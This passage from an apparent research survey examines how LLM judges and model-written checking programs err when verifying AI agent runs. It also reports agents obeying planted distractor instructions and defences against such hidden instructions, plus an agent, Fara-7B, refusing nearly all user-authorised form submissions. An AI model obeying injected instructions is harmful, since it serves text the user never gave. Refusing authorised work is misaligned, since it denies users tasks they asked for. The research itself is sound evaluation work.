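Judges also generally lean towards approving what an agent did. Andrade and colleagues call this agreement bias in multimodal models, which read images as well as text.

They collected about 1,300 runs from OSWorld and from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images. The agents succeeded in 22 percent of the OSWorld runs and 47 percent of the VisualWebArena runs. Each judge received the full sequence of screenshots and actions and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". The team counted partial success as failure. They used the benchmarks' own checking programs as the reference, after correcting clear errors in the VisualWebArena programs.

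The table gives results for six of the 14 model settings they tested, in percent.

| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning | 92 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 64 |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 86 | 78 |

All 14 settings were better at recognising success than failure. Andrade and colleagues say in their summary that judges detected as few as 50 percent of failures, but the rate was lower in four settings. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better. However, the strongest judges in Sun and colleagues' 2026 comparison still leaned towards acceptance.

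Stronger models do better partly because they are stricter. GPT-5 rejected more failed runs than the other models in the table, but it also accepted fewer successful ones. Rosset and colleagues saw a sharper trade-off when they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's evaluator. On their internal set of runs, the share of failed runs it wrongly accepted fell from 45 to 10 percent, while the share of successful runs it wrongly rejected rose from 24 to 44 percent.

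Common ways of improving a judge helped little. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 44 percent of failed runs when it gave a verdict directly and 47 percent when it first reasoned step by step. The rate was 48 percent with a majority vote over eight verdicts, 53 percent with written criteria tailored to the benchmark, and 55 percent with extended reasoning. It fell to 36 percent when the answer was restricted to success or failure. Voting cannot help much when a single verdict on a failed run is wrong about half the time, because the majority is then likely to be wrong too.

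A low rate of detected failures doesn't show which constraint the judge missed, or whether it missed one. Some evidence suggests that judges often know the constraint but fail to use it. When Andrade and colleagues asked a model to describe good behaviour before it saw the run, it usually gave a good description, and their remedy, self-grounded verification, relies on this. When the same model saw the run, its reasoning often justified what the agent had done. They suspect this comes from how models learn from text and from human approval, but they did not test it.

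Trust in the agent's own account, the cause that Sun and colleagues emphasise, also doesn't fully explain the problem. Andrade and colleagues gave their judges no text written directly by the agent, and the bias remained. Some of it comes from poor perception. Many of the errors that remained after their remedy came from the models' difficulty in combining visual information with text.

### Ignored constraints and invisible ones

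A judge may also fail to enforce a constraint because the evidence doesn't show the violation. Wei and colleagues compared an LLM judge with their coded checks on 120 finished runs, which human annotators also assessed. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps relevant to each check, and examined the screenshots from those steps. It could also ask for more.

| Agreement with human annotators | Coded checks | LLM judge |
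|---|---|---|
| Individual checks | 97.3% | 92.2% |
| Whole tasks | 113 of 120 | 95 of 120 |

A gap of five percentage points on individual checks grew to 15 points on whole tasks, because a single wrong check can change the verdict. Both methods used the same checklist, so the judge's extra errors must have come from applying some checks too loosely or misjudging the evidence for them, not from leaving a requirement off the list.

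Wei and colleagues attribute these misses mainly to the evidence judges are given. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells, but it typed "alpha beta" into one. On screen, the two look almost the same, especially if the grid lines are thin or the image has been shrunk. A program can read each cell's contents directly from the file. In another case, the decisive evidence was an error message in a terminal and a missing output file, which a screenshot may not show.

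These cases differ from the Porsche run, where the list showed the cheaper car. The annotator in that run already had the necessary evidence but did not compare the prices, so more evidence would not have helped. With the two spreadsheet cells, a reminder to check every requirement would not help, because the judge may already know that the words belong in separate cells.

The comparison somewhat favours code. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with requirements that code could not fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. They also corrected their coded checks by comparing them with an LLM judge on other runs. Even before those corrections, the coded checks agreed with the annotators on 85.2 percent of the 120 tasks, compared with 79 percent for the judge.

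Code can also miss what is visible on screen. In a photo-editing task, the agent tagged three images correctly and the judge saw the tags on screen, but the code looked for them in the wrong database, so four of the ten checks failed.

A developer can often separate the two causes by giving the judge the missing evidence as text, such as a list of the spreadsheet's cells and their contents. If the judge now rejects the run with "alpha beta" in one cell, the problem was the screenshot. If it still accepts the run, it is ignoring the constraint.

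## Why do judges demand things the user never asked for?

In one task from the study by Rosset and colleagues, the agent must find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite for the coming Saturday, then find songs on Spotify by any of the performing artists. An early version of their verifier generated seven checks for this task. Four covered the event's details, its list of artists, the Spotify search and the songs. The other three were phantom criteria, because they required ticket information, a link to the event page and Spotify URLs, none of which the user had requested.

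The agent earned five of nine points, or 0.56, and failed. The improved rubric left out the three phantom checks, which were worth one point each. The same run then earned five of six points, or 0.83, and passed.

Even the improved rubric adds requirements the user never stated. It gives a point for songs only if the agent lists three to five titles per artist, although the user asked for songs without giving a number. This agent met the condition, so the addition didn't affect its score. If it had listed only two titles per artist, it would have dropped to four points out of six and failed.

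In another example, the agent had to find the cheapest hotel in Jakarta with a rating of at least 8 out of 10, then the nearest coffee shop. The early rubric also required the hotel's total price and street address, and the agent scored two points out of eight. Without these phantom criteria, the agent would have scored two out of four, which is still too low because the early rubric also gave no credit for identifying the hotel. The improved rubric gave full marks for the hotel search and the choice of hotel.

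Rosset and colleagues say that models often add phantom criteria, but they don't give a rate. They informally estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in their verifier's agreement with human labels. That estimate also includes other corrections to the rubrics, such as not deducting points for the same mistake under several checks.

### What an extra check costs

Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted checks and the agent meets all of them. It scores 3/3, or 1.0. If the model that writes the rubric adds three phantom checks and the agent meets none of them, the score falls to 3/6, or 0.5, well below a pass mark of 0.8. More generally, an agent that meets all n real checks and none of m phantom ones scores

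n / (n + m).

This reaches 0.8 only if m is at most a quarter of n. With three real checks, a single unmet phantom check lowers the score to 3/4, or 0.75. A rubric with four real checks can have one unmet phantom check and still reach 0.8, and a rubric with eight can have two. Short, simple instructions are the most vulnerable because they have the fewest real checks.

If a run must pass every check, failing a single check the user never asked for fails the whole run, no matter how many real checks it passes. Some runs will pass the extra checks by luck. But if a correct run has a 50% chance of passing each of three extra checks, and the three are independent, only one correct run in eight will pass.

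Justified checks also add errors, because the judge gets some of them wrong. If a judge is right about each of ten checks 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it is right about all ten only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

| Number of checks | All judged correctly, at 95% per check | All judged correctly, at 90% per check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% |
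| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% |

These figures are also the chance that a strict verifier accepts a run that meets every requirement. With ten checks at 95 percent accuracy, the verifier wrongly rejects 40 percent of such runs. It accepts a run that violates exactly one requirement only if the judge misses that violation and gets the other nine checks right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3 percent. So even if every check is justified, a judge that errs equally often in both directions on single checks can produce a verifier that mostly errs by rejecting good runs.

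The errors are unlikely to be independent. One misread screenshot can spoil several checks in the same run, so the same number of errors affects fewer runs. The LLM judge tested by Wei and colleagues agreed with human annotators on 92.2 percent of individual checks and 79 percent of whole tasks. With ten checks per task and independent errors, whole-task agreement would have been about 44 percent. Either most of their tasks had fewer than ten checks, or the errors clustered, or both.

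### Expanding a requirement that is already written down

Phantom criteria appear when a model writes the rubric. A judge can also add to a check that somebody else wrote, by reading more into it than the words say. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, studied this stage separately. In their benchmark, RuVerBench, a judge receives an agent's output and a single check, and decides whether the output satisfies it. (They call each check a rubric.)

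RuVerBench has 2,458 instances in two domains. In the 1,615 deep research instances, the judge sees a question and the long report an agent wrote to answer it. In the 843 agentic coding instances, the judge sees the whole trajectory of an agent's work on a software project. The reports average about 7,100 tokens and the coding trajectories about 49,400.

The checks come from four existing benchmarks. Peng and colleagues removed checks that called for personal taste, depended on missing information or combined several independent conditions. Two groups of annotators then labelled every instance separately. They agreed on 90.4 percent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, and the team settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence. Under the guidelines, annotators were to accept paraphrases and not add requirements that the check didn't state. A judge that adds a requirement and rejects an output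 for not meeting it will therefore usually disagree with the human label.

The score is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to satisfied and unsatisfied checks:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of satisfied checks accepted + share of unsatisfied checks rejected)

Peng and colleagues calculate it separately for four categories of check in each domain and average the results. A judge that accepts everything scores 50. The table shows eight of the 18 models they tested.

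| Judge | Deep research | Agentic coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| *Human annotators, average* | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models came close to the human annotators in both domains, though the human scores are somewhat inflated because the annotators' own labels went into the final labels they were compared with. Coding was harder for nearly every model, probably because the evidence is spread over a much longer record. A model that scores near 90 can still give many wrong verdicts on whole runs, as the right-hand column of the previous table suggests, although balanced accuracy is not quite the same as the share of checks judged correctly.

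Peng and colleagues read the leading models' incorrect judgments and compared the models' reasons with those of the human annotators. They found two main types of error. In partial satisfaction, the judge treats a fragment of evidence as meeting the whole check, which is one of the ways judges overlook constraints. In requirement expansion, the judge adds a condition the check doesn't call for, such as a particular wording or an explanation. They don't report how many errors were of each type.

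In one example, a research report described GitHub filters that catch code matching public code. A human annotator judged that the report satisfied the check. Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed because the report described the filters without explicitly calling them a necessary mitigation measure.

A judge can also wrongly accept a run by replacing a stated standard with an unstated one. A check in one coding task required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted this because the user's message was in English. Matching the user's language is a sensible general rule, but the instructions for this task required Chinese.

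### Strictness that changes with the task

GPT-5.4 scored highest in coding, but it was also strict there. Peng and colleagues found that it often treated optional or untriggered conditions as requirements. Suppose a project has the rule "If you change the database, add a migration file". An agent that never touches the database has not broken the rule, but a judge that makes this mistake will fail it for having no migration file.

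Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive in coding and sometimes overlooked missing steps. In deep research, GPT-5.4 became more permissive, accepting partial reasoning and near-matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. So a developer can't assume that a model that is strict or lenient in one domain will be the same in another.

Balanced accuracy partly hides how many mistakes a strict judge makes. In the coding set, the agents had satisfied 698 of the 843 checks. A judge that wrongly rejects 5 percent of the satisfied checks makes about 35 mistakes, and one that wrongly accepts 5 percent of the unsatisfied checks makes about seven, but both lose roughly the same number of points. The small number of unsatisfied checks also makes some category scores unreliable. The planning category has about 90 checks. If the unsatisfied checks are spread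 evenly across categories, perhaps 15 of those 90 are unsatisfied, and a single verdict on one of them would move a model's planning score by about three points.

The three leading models also made mostly different mistakes. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by 16.1 percent in deep research and 20.6 percent in coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that the errors depend more on the model than on how hard the check is.

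The low overlap supports this only in part. If overlap means the errors two models share, divided by all the errors either one makes, two models that each err independently on a tenth of the checks would overlap by only about 5 percent. The observed figures are several times higher, so some checks are probably hard for more than one model. Random variation would also lower the overlap, because a model can give different verdicts on the same check in two attempts. Comparing each model's errors across two attempts would show how much of the difference comes from chance. Peng and colleagues also tested different prompts, several checks per call and majority voting, but those experiments measure overall accuracy and don't count expanded requirements.

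### Checking programs that reject valid solutions

A model that writes a checking program faces a harder version of the same problem, because it must decide what to require before any run exists. Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instruction and environment for each of 222 tasks and asked them to write a program that passes or fails any proposed solution. They then tested the programs on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions that the models had not seen. The valid ones included a reference solution for each task, versions with cosmetic changes, and solutions that met the goal in a different way. The invalid ones ranged from unfinished work to deliberate attempts to fool the program.

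The programs accepted between 21.1 and 70.2 percent of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2 and 96.3 percent of invalid ones, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had the best overall result, accepting 67.4 percent of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6 percent of invalid ones. Averaged over all 19 models, the gap between the two rates depended heavily on the type of task.

| What the program has to check | Tasks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
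|---|---|---|---|
| The functions the agent called | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| The agent's actions and the resulting state of the software | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| The agent's changes to code | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

Unusual solutions that the model didn't foresee explain only part of the problem, because GPT-6 Astra's programs also rejected 31 percent of the reference solutions. They rejected 32 percent of the solutions with cosmetic changes and 43 percent of those that took a different approach.

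In records covering nine of the models, between 87.9 and 96.0 percent of all wrong rejections came from programs that failed every solution to their task, valid or invalid. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern when they had GPT-6 Astra write four further sets of programs. In each set, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected every solution, between 123 and 135 accepted every valid one, and only a few fell in between. A model with a low acceptance rate therefore tends to write programs that work well on some tasks and reject every solution on others, rather than programs that are slightly too strict on every task.

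To find out why, Yin and colleagues read the code of selected programs from these four sets. They traced 119 wrong rejections to unjustified checks in 16 programs.

| Unjustified check | Programs | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects permitted ways of writing a value | 5 | 35 |
| Rejects tool calls that the user is authorised to make | 3 | 27 |
| Uses an incomplete list of words for a category | 3 | 27 |
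| Leaves permitted read-only tools off a list of allowed tools | 2 | 18 |
| Forbids changes to source files that the task allows | 3 | 12 |

In one banking task, the agent had to submit a credit card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. The checking program contained a list of allowed tools, meant to catch unrelated changes to the customer's records. The list left out a permitted query that only reads the customer's dispute history. All nine valid solutions used this query, and the program rejected them all.

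Another task was to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. One program rejected any fix that changed a file named `__init__.py`, although the instruction allowed changes to ordinary source files and all four valid solutions changed a file with that name. When GPT-6 Astra ran in another harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, it wrote a different program for the same task. This program protected the test files but allowed changes to ordinary source files, and it accepted all four valid solutions. Both programs rejected all ten invalid solutions, so banning changes to `__init__.py` brought no benefit in these cases.

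The models could test their programs before submitting them, but the tests didn't expose the unjustified checks. In eight of the 16 cases, the model tried only solutions that the unjustified check already allowed. For the Django task, it tested a repair in `query.py`, which the ban didn't affect. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, nor would more tests with invalid solutions, since a program can reject those for the wrong reason.

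In the other eight cases, the model submitted its program without ever seeing it accept a valid solution, and acknowledged in its final message that the testing was incomplete. The limit of 20 executions per task may have contributed. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used all 20 in 77 of 127 runs in one harness and 98 in another, compared with four and 21 at low effort.

These 16 programs show how unjustified checks arise but not how common they are, because Yin and colleagues selected them to explain failures they had already seen. They also identified the causes by reading the code, without removing each check and rerunning the program. Some wrong rejections have causes other than invented requirements. For a retail task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program that expected structured data where the software returned a plain user ID. The program rejected all nine valid solutions before checking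 the result of the task.

*Veritas*, a study of model-written checking programs, also found that they err mainly by rejecting correct solutions. Tests written by people have the same problem. According to figures cited in *Veritas*, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and flagged 61.1 percent of them for tests that could reject valid solutions.

### Possible causes

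The evidence is strongest for differences in how strictly models apply the same checks. Rosset and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the rubrics for 140 runs and had seven models score the runs. With GPT-5.1 as the scorer, the verifier rejected 14 percent of the runs that people had labelled successful, compared with 28 percent with GPT-5.2. When each model also wrote its own rubrics, the figures were 15 and 28 percent. The prompt for writing rubrics already forbade phantom criteria, so this experiment provides little evidence about judges without that rule. But it shows that wrong rejections still occur with the rule in place. In the main comparison, the finished verifier rejected 32 percent of successful runs and accepted only 1 percent of failed ones.

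Some of these rejections come from faults that few users would mind. During development, the verifier failed runs because the agent had assumed without proof that most Coursera courses can be taken for free, or had not distinguished an apartment from a rental unit. An AI research agent later changed the verifier's prompt to ask whether a reasonable user would find the output useful. Rosset and colleagues credit this change with correcting more than ten wrong rejections, but the research agent changed other rules in the same round, and those may account for some of the corrections.

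Telling a model to look for faults also makes it stricter. Li and colleagues found this with their flaw-seeking reviewer, although invented requirements may explain only some of its additional rejections.

More reasoning seems to have little effect. When Yin and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of valid solutions its programs accepted rose by 2.8 percentage points in one harness and fell by 0.6 in the other. The high-effort runs often reached the limit on executions, which may have hidden a larger benefit.

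A model may also think of one good solution and turn that solution's incidental features into requirements. The self-tests fit this explanation well, because the solutions the models tried stayed within the limits of their own unjustified checks. But nobody has tested it directly, for example by showing a model several different solutions before it writes its checks and then counting how many checks are unjustified.

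A plausible but untested explanation for phantom criteria in rubrics is that the model describes a thorough answer instead of a sufficient one. Most of the phantom criteria in Rosset and colleagues' examples require extra information, such as a ticket price, a link, a street address or a course syllabus. Developers train language models to be helpful assistants, and a helpful assistant might well include these details. An experimenter could test this by having the same model write an ideal answer to each instruction and checking whether the phantom criteria match the extra details in that answer.

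The answers the judge can choose from may also contribute. In RuVerBench's coding tasks, the judge must answer "success" if the agent clearly followed the requirement, and "fail" if it violated the requirement or "failed to follow it when it should apply". If a requirement's condition was never triggered, the agent had nothing to follow, so "success" fits poorly and the judge might lean towards "fail". This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 received the same prompt and were more permissive. Offering "does not apply" as a third answer would show how much of GPT-5.4's strictness comes from the forced choice.

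## When should a requirement the user did not state still count?

Users leave some requirements out of their instructions, and a verifier should still check the ones the task needs. Someone who asks an agent to buy a kettle doesn't add that the agent should buy only one and send it to their own address. A verifier that checked only the stated requirements would pass an agent that bought three.

### Four kinds of unstated expectation

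One way to decide is to imagine a run that does everything the instruction states but ignores the unstated requirement, and consider what the user would end up with.

| Kind of expectation | What the user is left with if the agent ignores it | Example | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Not what they asked for | Completing the checkout, when told to buy | Yes |
| No side effects | What they asked for, plus something to undo or pay for | Not adding a warranty | Yes, if the effect matters |
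| Convention | What they asked for, in another form or place | Giving a price to the cent | Depends on how they will use it |
| Preference | What they asked for, without a possible extra | Adding a link to the event page | No |

The same expectation can belong to different kinds in different situations. In the spreadsheet example, the instruction asked for euros with no decimals and didn't mention saving. If the agent works on a remote machine that is wiped after the run, an unsaved change disappears, so saving is a necessity. If the user is watching the open workbook, the cells already show euros, and the user can save the change or undo it. Saving could even be a harmful side effect, for example if it overwrote the only copy of a file the user wanted to reformat only for a presentation.

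The instruction is the same in all these cases, so the judge can't determine whether saving is required by reading it more closely. That depends on how the user will receive the result. A checking program that reads the cell format from the saved file will reject every unsaved run, but this only shows that saving is necessary for the score. The benchmark's designers could avoid the problem by adding "and save the file" to the instruction.

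### The reasonable-user rule

Rosset and colleagues base their outcome score on a single test, whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The judge takes the position of the person who gave the instruction and is now looking at the end result. Because users differ, the judge should focus on the user's primary intent.

They expect most users to forgive an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6, but not one that buys a warranty along with the product. If the user asks for a restaurant table through Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable, they assume the user mainly wants the table and is flexible about the site unless the user says otherwise. Their hardest case is a question asking where NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, is being hosted. They leave open whether an answer may omit the secondary venue in Mexico City.

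In the Resy case, unlike the warranty case, the user did name the site. The rule therefore both adds requirements the user left out and lets the judge relax ones the user wrote down. Relaxing requirements is riskier, because a judge that relaxes too much will overlook constraints. For example, rounding is harmless if the user only wants a rough idea of the price, but if the user wants the cheaper of two items at $5.95 and $6.05, rounding both to $6 hides which one is cheaper.

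Rosset and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether an agent must use the booking site the user named. They list failing to try that site and silently switching to another as agent errors. But they also count a run as successful if the agent was blocked, found another source and delivered the right result. The two rules are compatible if the agent must try Resy first and report any switch. This requirement is sensible because it lets the user cancel the booking, but it doesn't follow from primary intent alone.

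Their verifier looks for side effects in a separate step after scoring the rubric, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor on Amazon and AutoZone, and the agent also put the sensor in the cart. Under their rules, a side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure, and it lowers the process score according to how serious it is. This case seems less clear than the warranty case, because the user can empty a cart with a click and some shops show the final shipping cost only in the cart. However, this user had asked the agent to check the product pages.

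Side effects were rare in their web runs. Across three benchmarks and two agents, the verifier found 0.2 to 2 side-effect errors per 100 runs, compared with 21 to 79 errors in selecting the right item or value. Judges can also report side effects that people don't see. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to flag runs with unnecessary actions that could have unintended effects. Human experts agreed with at most 7.2 percent of its flags, whether it saw screenshots, page text, both or neither. Newer models may do better, but a general instruction to look for side effects could produce many wrong rejections.

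### The case for the letter of the instruction

The opposing view is that a verifier should hold the agent to what the instruction literally says. Its main advantage is that anyone can compare a check with the user's words. A reasonable user is hypothetical, and a judge that assumes this user would like links and street addresses will bring back phantom criteria.

Users may also have reasons for a specific request that the judge can't see. Someone who names Resy may have a gift card for it, and someone who asks for an exact price may need it for an expense claim. If the judge accepts another booking site or an approximate price because most users wouldn't mind, it will pass runs that fail the few who meant exactly what they wrote.

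*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of web agents, describes a run that supports this view. The agent had to find five LinkedIn listings for chemistry research scientist jobs in Madison, Wisconsin, where the user would be an early applicant. One of the five jobs it returned was in Verona, a suburb of Madison. The judge scored the process 0.94 but failed the outcome because of the location.

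The literal reading gives the better verdict here, though it looks harsh because many people who want to work in Madison would consider a job in Verona. The user had told the agent to return the listings it found if there were fewer than five, so it had no need to fill the list with a job from another town. This verdict came from a judge built on the Universal Verifier, so asking about a reasonable user doesn't always make a judge lenient.

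A literal verifier can also reject the warranty if it reads "buy the product" as "buy the product and nothing else". Awadallah and colleagues apply this reading on simulated websites, where they control the database. Their software compares the database before and after the run, and a language model judges whether the intended change, and no other, was made. But even a correct purchase might change the stock level and create an invoice, so the judge still has to decide which changes belong to the task.

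The literal view is weakest when following the words of a task would require bad behaviour. Some tasks in WebTailBench, a benchmark of web tasks, tell the agent to buy something without giving it the customer's details. The original verifier penalised agents that stopped at the customer-details page, although they could only have continued by inventing personal information. Awadallah and colleagues changed the verifier so that stopping there counts as success. An agent trained on the old verdicts would have had a reason to make up an address, even though no user had explicitly forbidden it.

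Fixed rules also reject valid solutions that their writers didn't foresee. Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' own rule-based checks accepted only 55.9 percent of the runs that human experts considered successful. Not all of these rejections come from reading the instruction literally, because a rule can be stricter than the instruction's wording. In one of their examples, the user wants to make an offer on a listing for a Google Pixel phone, and the agent might choose an equally valid listing other than the one the rule specifies.

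The literal wording is the safer default for values and scopes the user wrote down, and a judge should relax one only for a reason found in the instruction itself. The wording offers little guidance on what the user left out, so there the judge has to consider what the user would expect. A literal reading can also be stricter than one based on the user's intent. In the NeurIPS question, a complete answer to "where" includes both venues, though a user who only wants the main location might be satisfied with one.

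### People disagree about the same runs

Human experts can also reach different verdicts on the same run. Among runs in which the agent stopped before reaching its step limit, AgentRewardBench's annotators labelled 312 successful. An expert re-examined 30 high-quality runs from this group for Rosset and colleagues and rejected eight (27 percent). By contrast, two AgentRewardBench annotators agreed on success in 89.3 percent of the runs that both labelled.

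The sample is small, so even if it was representative, the expert might have rejected anywhere from about 14 to 44 percent of all such runs. It contained only runs that the annotators had passed, so it could show where they were more lenient than the expert but not where they were stricter. The only example Rosset and colleagues present is the run with the phone screenshot, where the agent violated a requirement the user had stated, so it is unclear how many of the eight rejections depended on unstated requirements.

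The two teams' guidelines differ on unstated requirements. Lù and colleagues asked their annotators separate questions about success and side effects. If an agent bought several irrelevant products when the user wanted one, the annotators would flag a side effect whether or not they counted the task as successful. Rosset and colleagues would normally fail the run, so two careful people could agree on everything that happened in it and still label it differently.

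A high rate of false rejections can mean that a judge is over-strict and invents requirements, but it can also mean that the judge and the annotators follow different rules. For example, a judge that gave the same verdicts as the expert on the 30 runs would make no mistakes by the expert's labels, but it would wrongly reject 27 percent of the runs that the original labels count as successful.

A critic who calls a judge over-strict should name the check that caused the rejection and explain why the task didn't need it. This is easy when the judge required a link to an event page, but hard when it required the agent to save a file, unless the critic knows how the user will receive that file. Calling a judge too lenient requires a similar explanation, because a judge that ignores harmless side effects may be following the AgentRewardBench guidelines.

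### Deciding when the agent should have asked

Sometimes the user leaves out so much that the agent can't complete the task without guessing, and the unstated requirement is to ask first. Awadallah and colleagues have a language model classify each task with three yes-or-no questions:

- Did the user give permission for an irreversible action, such as a payment or the submission of a form?
- Did the user fully specify the task, for example by giving the dates of a flight?
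- Did the user provide all the personal information that the task requires?

The answers describe eight types of task, each with its own expected behaviour. If a user asks for a standard room from December 20 to 25 but gives no personal details and no permission to book, the agent should fill in the dates, ask for the missing details, and ask again before submitting. If the user supplies everything for a contact form and says "Submit it", the agent should submit it without stopping.

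The model bases its answers on the instruction and on screenshots of the pages the agent visited, because the required fields may only become clear once the agent reaches the form. The same request can be fully specified on one website and incomplete on another, so a verifier given only the instruction could easily misjudge it. Even with screenshots, the model may mistake an optional phone number for a required one. The verifier will then require the agent to ask for it, which adds a requirement nobody stated.

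The label goes into the rubric, and a separate check compares the agent's behaviour with what the label requires. The pipeline discards any run in which the agent takes an irreversible step without approval, so the agent never trains on that run.

Asking for confirmation again after the user has given permission is an error. An earlier agent, Fara-7B, scored zero on test forms where the user had supplied all the information and told it to submit, because it refused nearly all of them as a privacy risk. A model trained on form-filling data scored about 80 percent. The Universal Verifier also fails an agent that stops before a purchase the user has already authorised.

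Rosset and colleagues are less strict about guessing. If the agent fills a gap in the instructions without asking, they fail the outcome only if the result doesn't match what the user intended. That seems fair to an agent that guesses correctly, but the judge then has to know an intention the user never wrote down. Requiring the agent to ask is easier to check, although it will annoy users whose wishes were obvious.

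### Requirements written outside the instruction

A requirement can also be written down somewhere other than the instruction. Mavali, Pape and colleagues studied this in *No More, No Less* (2026), using terminal agents, which work by typing commands. They took the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and removed details from each instruction until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer solve the task, excluding six tasks that remained solvable.

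They then put the missing details back as a cue in a place where the agent would probably find it, such as a code comment or the output of a command. Beside each cue they placed a distractor, a plausible instruction unrelated to the user's goal. In one task, the user wants to recover missing data from a database. The cue is a note that a log file is damaged and that there should be 11 records in total. The distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version in a separate file.

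The study measures two things. Cue utilisation, U, is how often the agent solves the task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks that it can solve with the full instruction. Distraction resistance, R, is how often the agent sees the distractor and doesn't carry it out. The overall score, called task alignment, is their product:

T = U × R

The table shows five of the ten agents, in percent.

| Agent | Tasks solved with the full instruction | U | R | T |
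|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 85 | 27 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 77 | 94 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 12 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51 | 66 | 50 | 33 |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31 | 72 | 52 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 made the best use of the cues, but it also carried out nearly three quarters of the distractors it saw. In many runs, agents completed the user's task and also carried out the distractor. A check on the task alone would pass those runs, but a verifier that looks for side effects might fail them. The distractors were harmless by design, so the low values of T don't mean these agents caused damage.

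In the database task, Claude Opus 4.7 used the cue but rejected the distractor because it was "not from the user", although the cue wasn't from the user either. The difference is that the agent needed the cue to recover the data, whereas the kernel version served no purpose. A judge can likewise decide whether text in a file creates a requirement by checking whether the agent needs it to complete the task.

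A verifier that writes its rubric from the instruction alone can't include the requirement for 11 records, so it might pass an agent that recovered nine. If it also reads the files, it might treat the distractor as a requirement and fail an agent for ignoring it. Mavali and colleagues tested agents, not judges, so their results don't show how often either mistake would happen, but they do show that relevance is hard to judge when an instruction seems to belong. MiniMax M2.7 resisted 88 percent of distractors unrelated to the task or its files, 68 percent of those that fit the files, and 50 percent of those that fit the task.

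Blocking all outside instructions can also remove details the agent needs. Mavali and colleagues tested six defences designed to stop agents from following instructions hidden in the material they read. One, SIC, removes these instructions before the agent sees them. With GPT-5.4 mini, it reduced the share of runs in which the agent carried out the distractor from 65 to 3 percent, but the share of tasks solved fell from 36 to 1 percent because SIC also removed the cues needed to solve them. Another defence, Task Shield, reduced the share of distractor runs to 7 percent with the same model while the agent still solved 33 percent of tasks, but it worked less well with the other two models tested. A judge told to ignore everything outside the user's instruction would probably miss necessary details in the same way.

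## How are these errors measured?

Researchers measure how often a judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with labels from a source they trust more, such as human experts. The comparison puts every run into one of four groups. In this invented example, a judge assesses 100 runs, 40 of which succeeded.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 30 | 10 | 40 |
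| Failed runs | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these counts:

- False acceptance rate = failed runs accepted / all failed runs = 12/60 = 20%
- False rejection rate = successful runs rejected / all successful runs = 10/40 = 25%
- Precision = successful runs accepted / all runs accepted = 30/42 = 71%
- Balanced accuracy = ½ × (30/40 + 48/60) = 77.5%
- Cohen's kappa = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = 0.55

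In the formula for kappa, p₀ is the share of verdicts that match the labels, here 78/100, and pₑ is the share that would be expected to match if the judge accepted 42 runs at random. The judge and the labels would then agree on success in 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.168 of cases and on failure in 0.58 × 0.60 = 0.348, so pₑ is 0.516. Kappa is (0.78 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516), or about 0.55.

Precision and kappa also depend on how many runs succeeded. If only 10 percent had succeeded, and the judge kept the same two error rates, precision would fall to 29 percent and kappa to 0.33, while balanced accuracy would stay at 77.5 percent. Precision or kappa values from different sets of runs therefore can't be compared directly.

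### What a single figure hides

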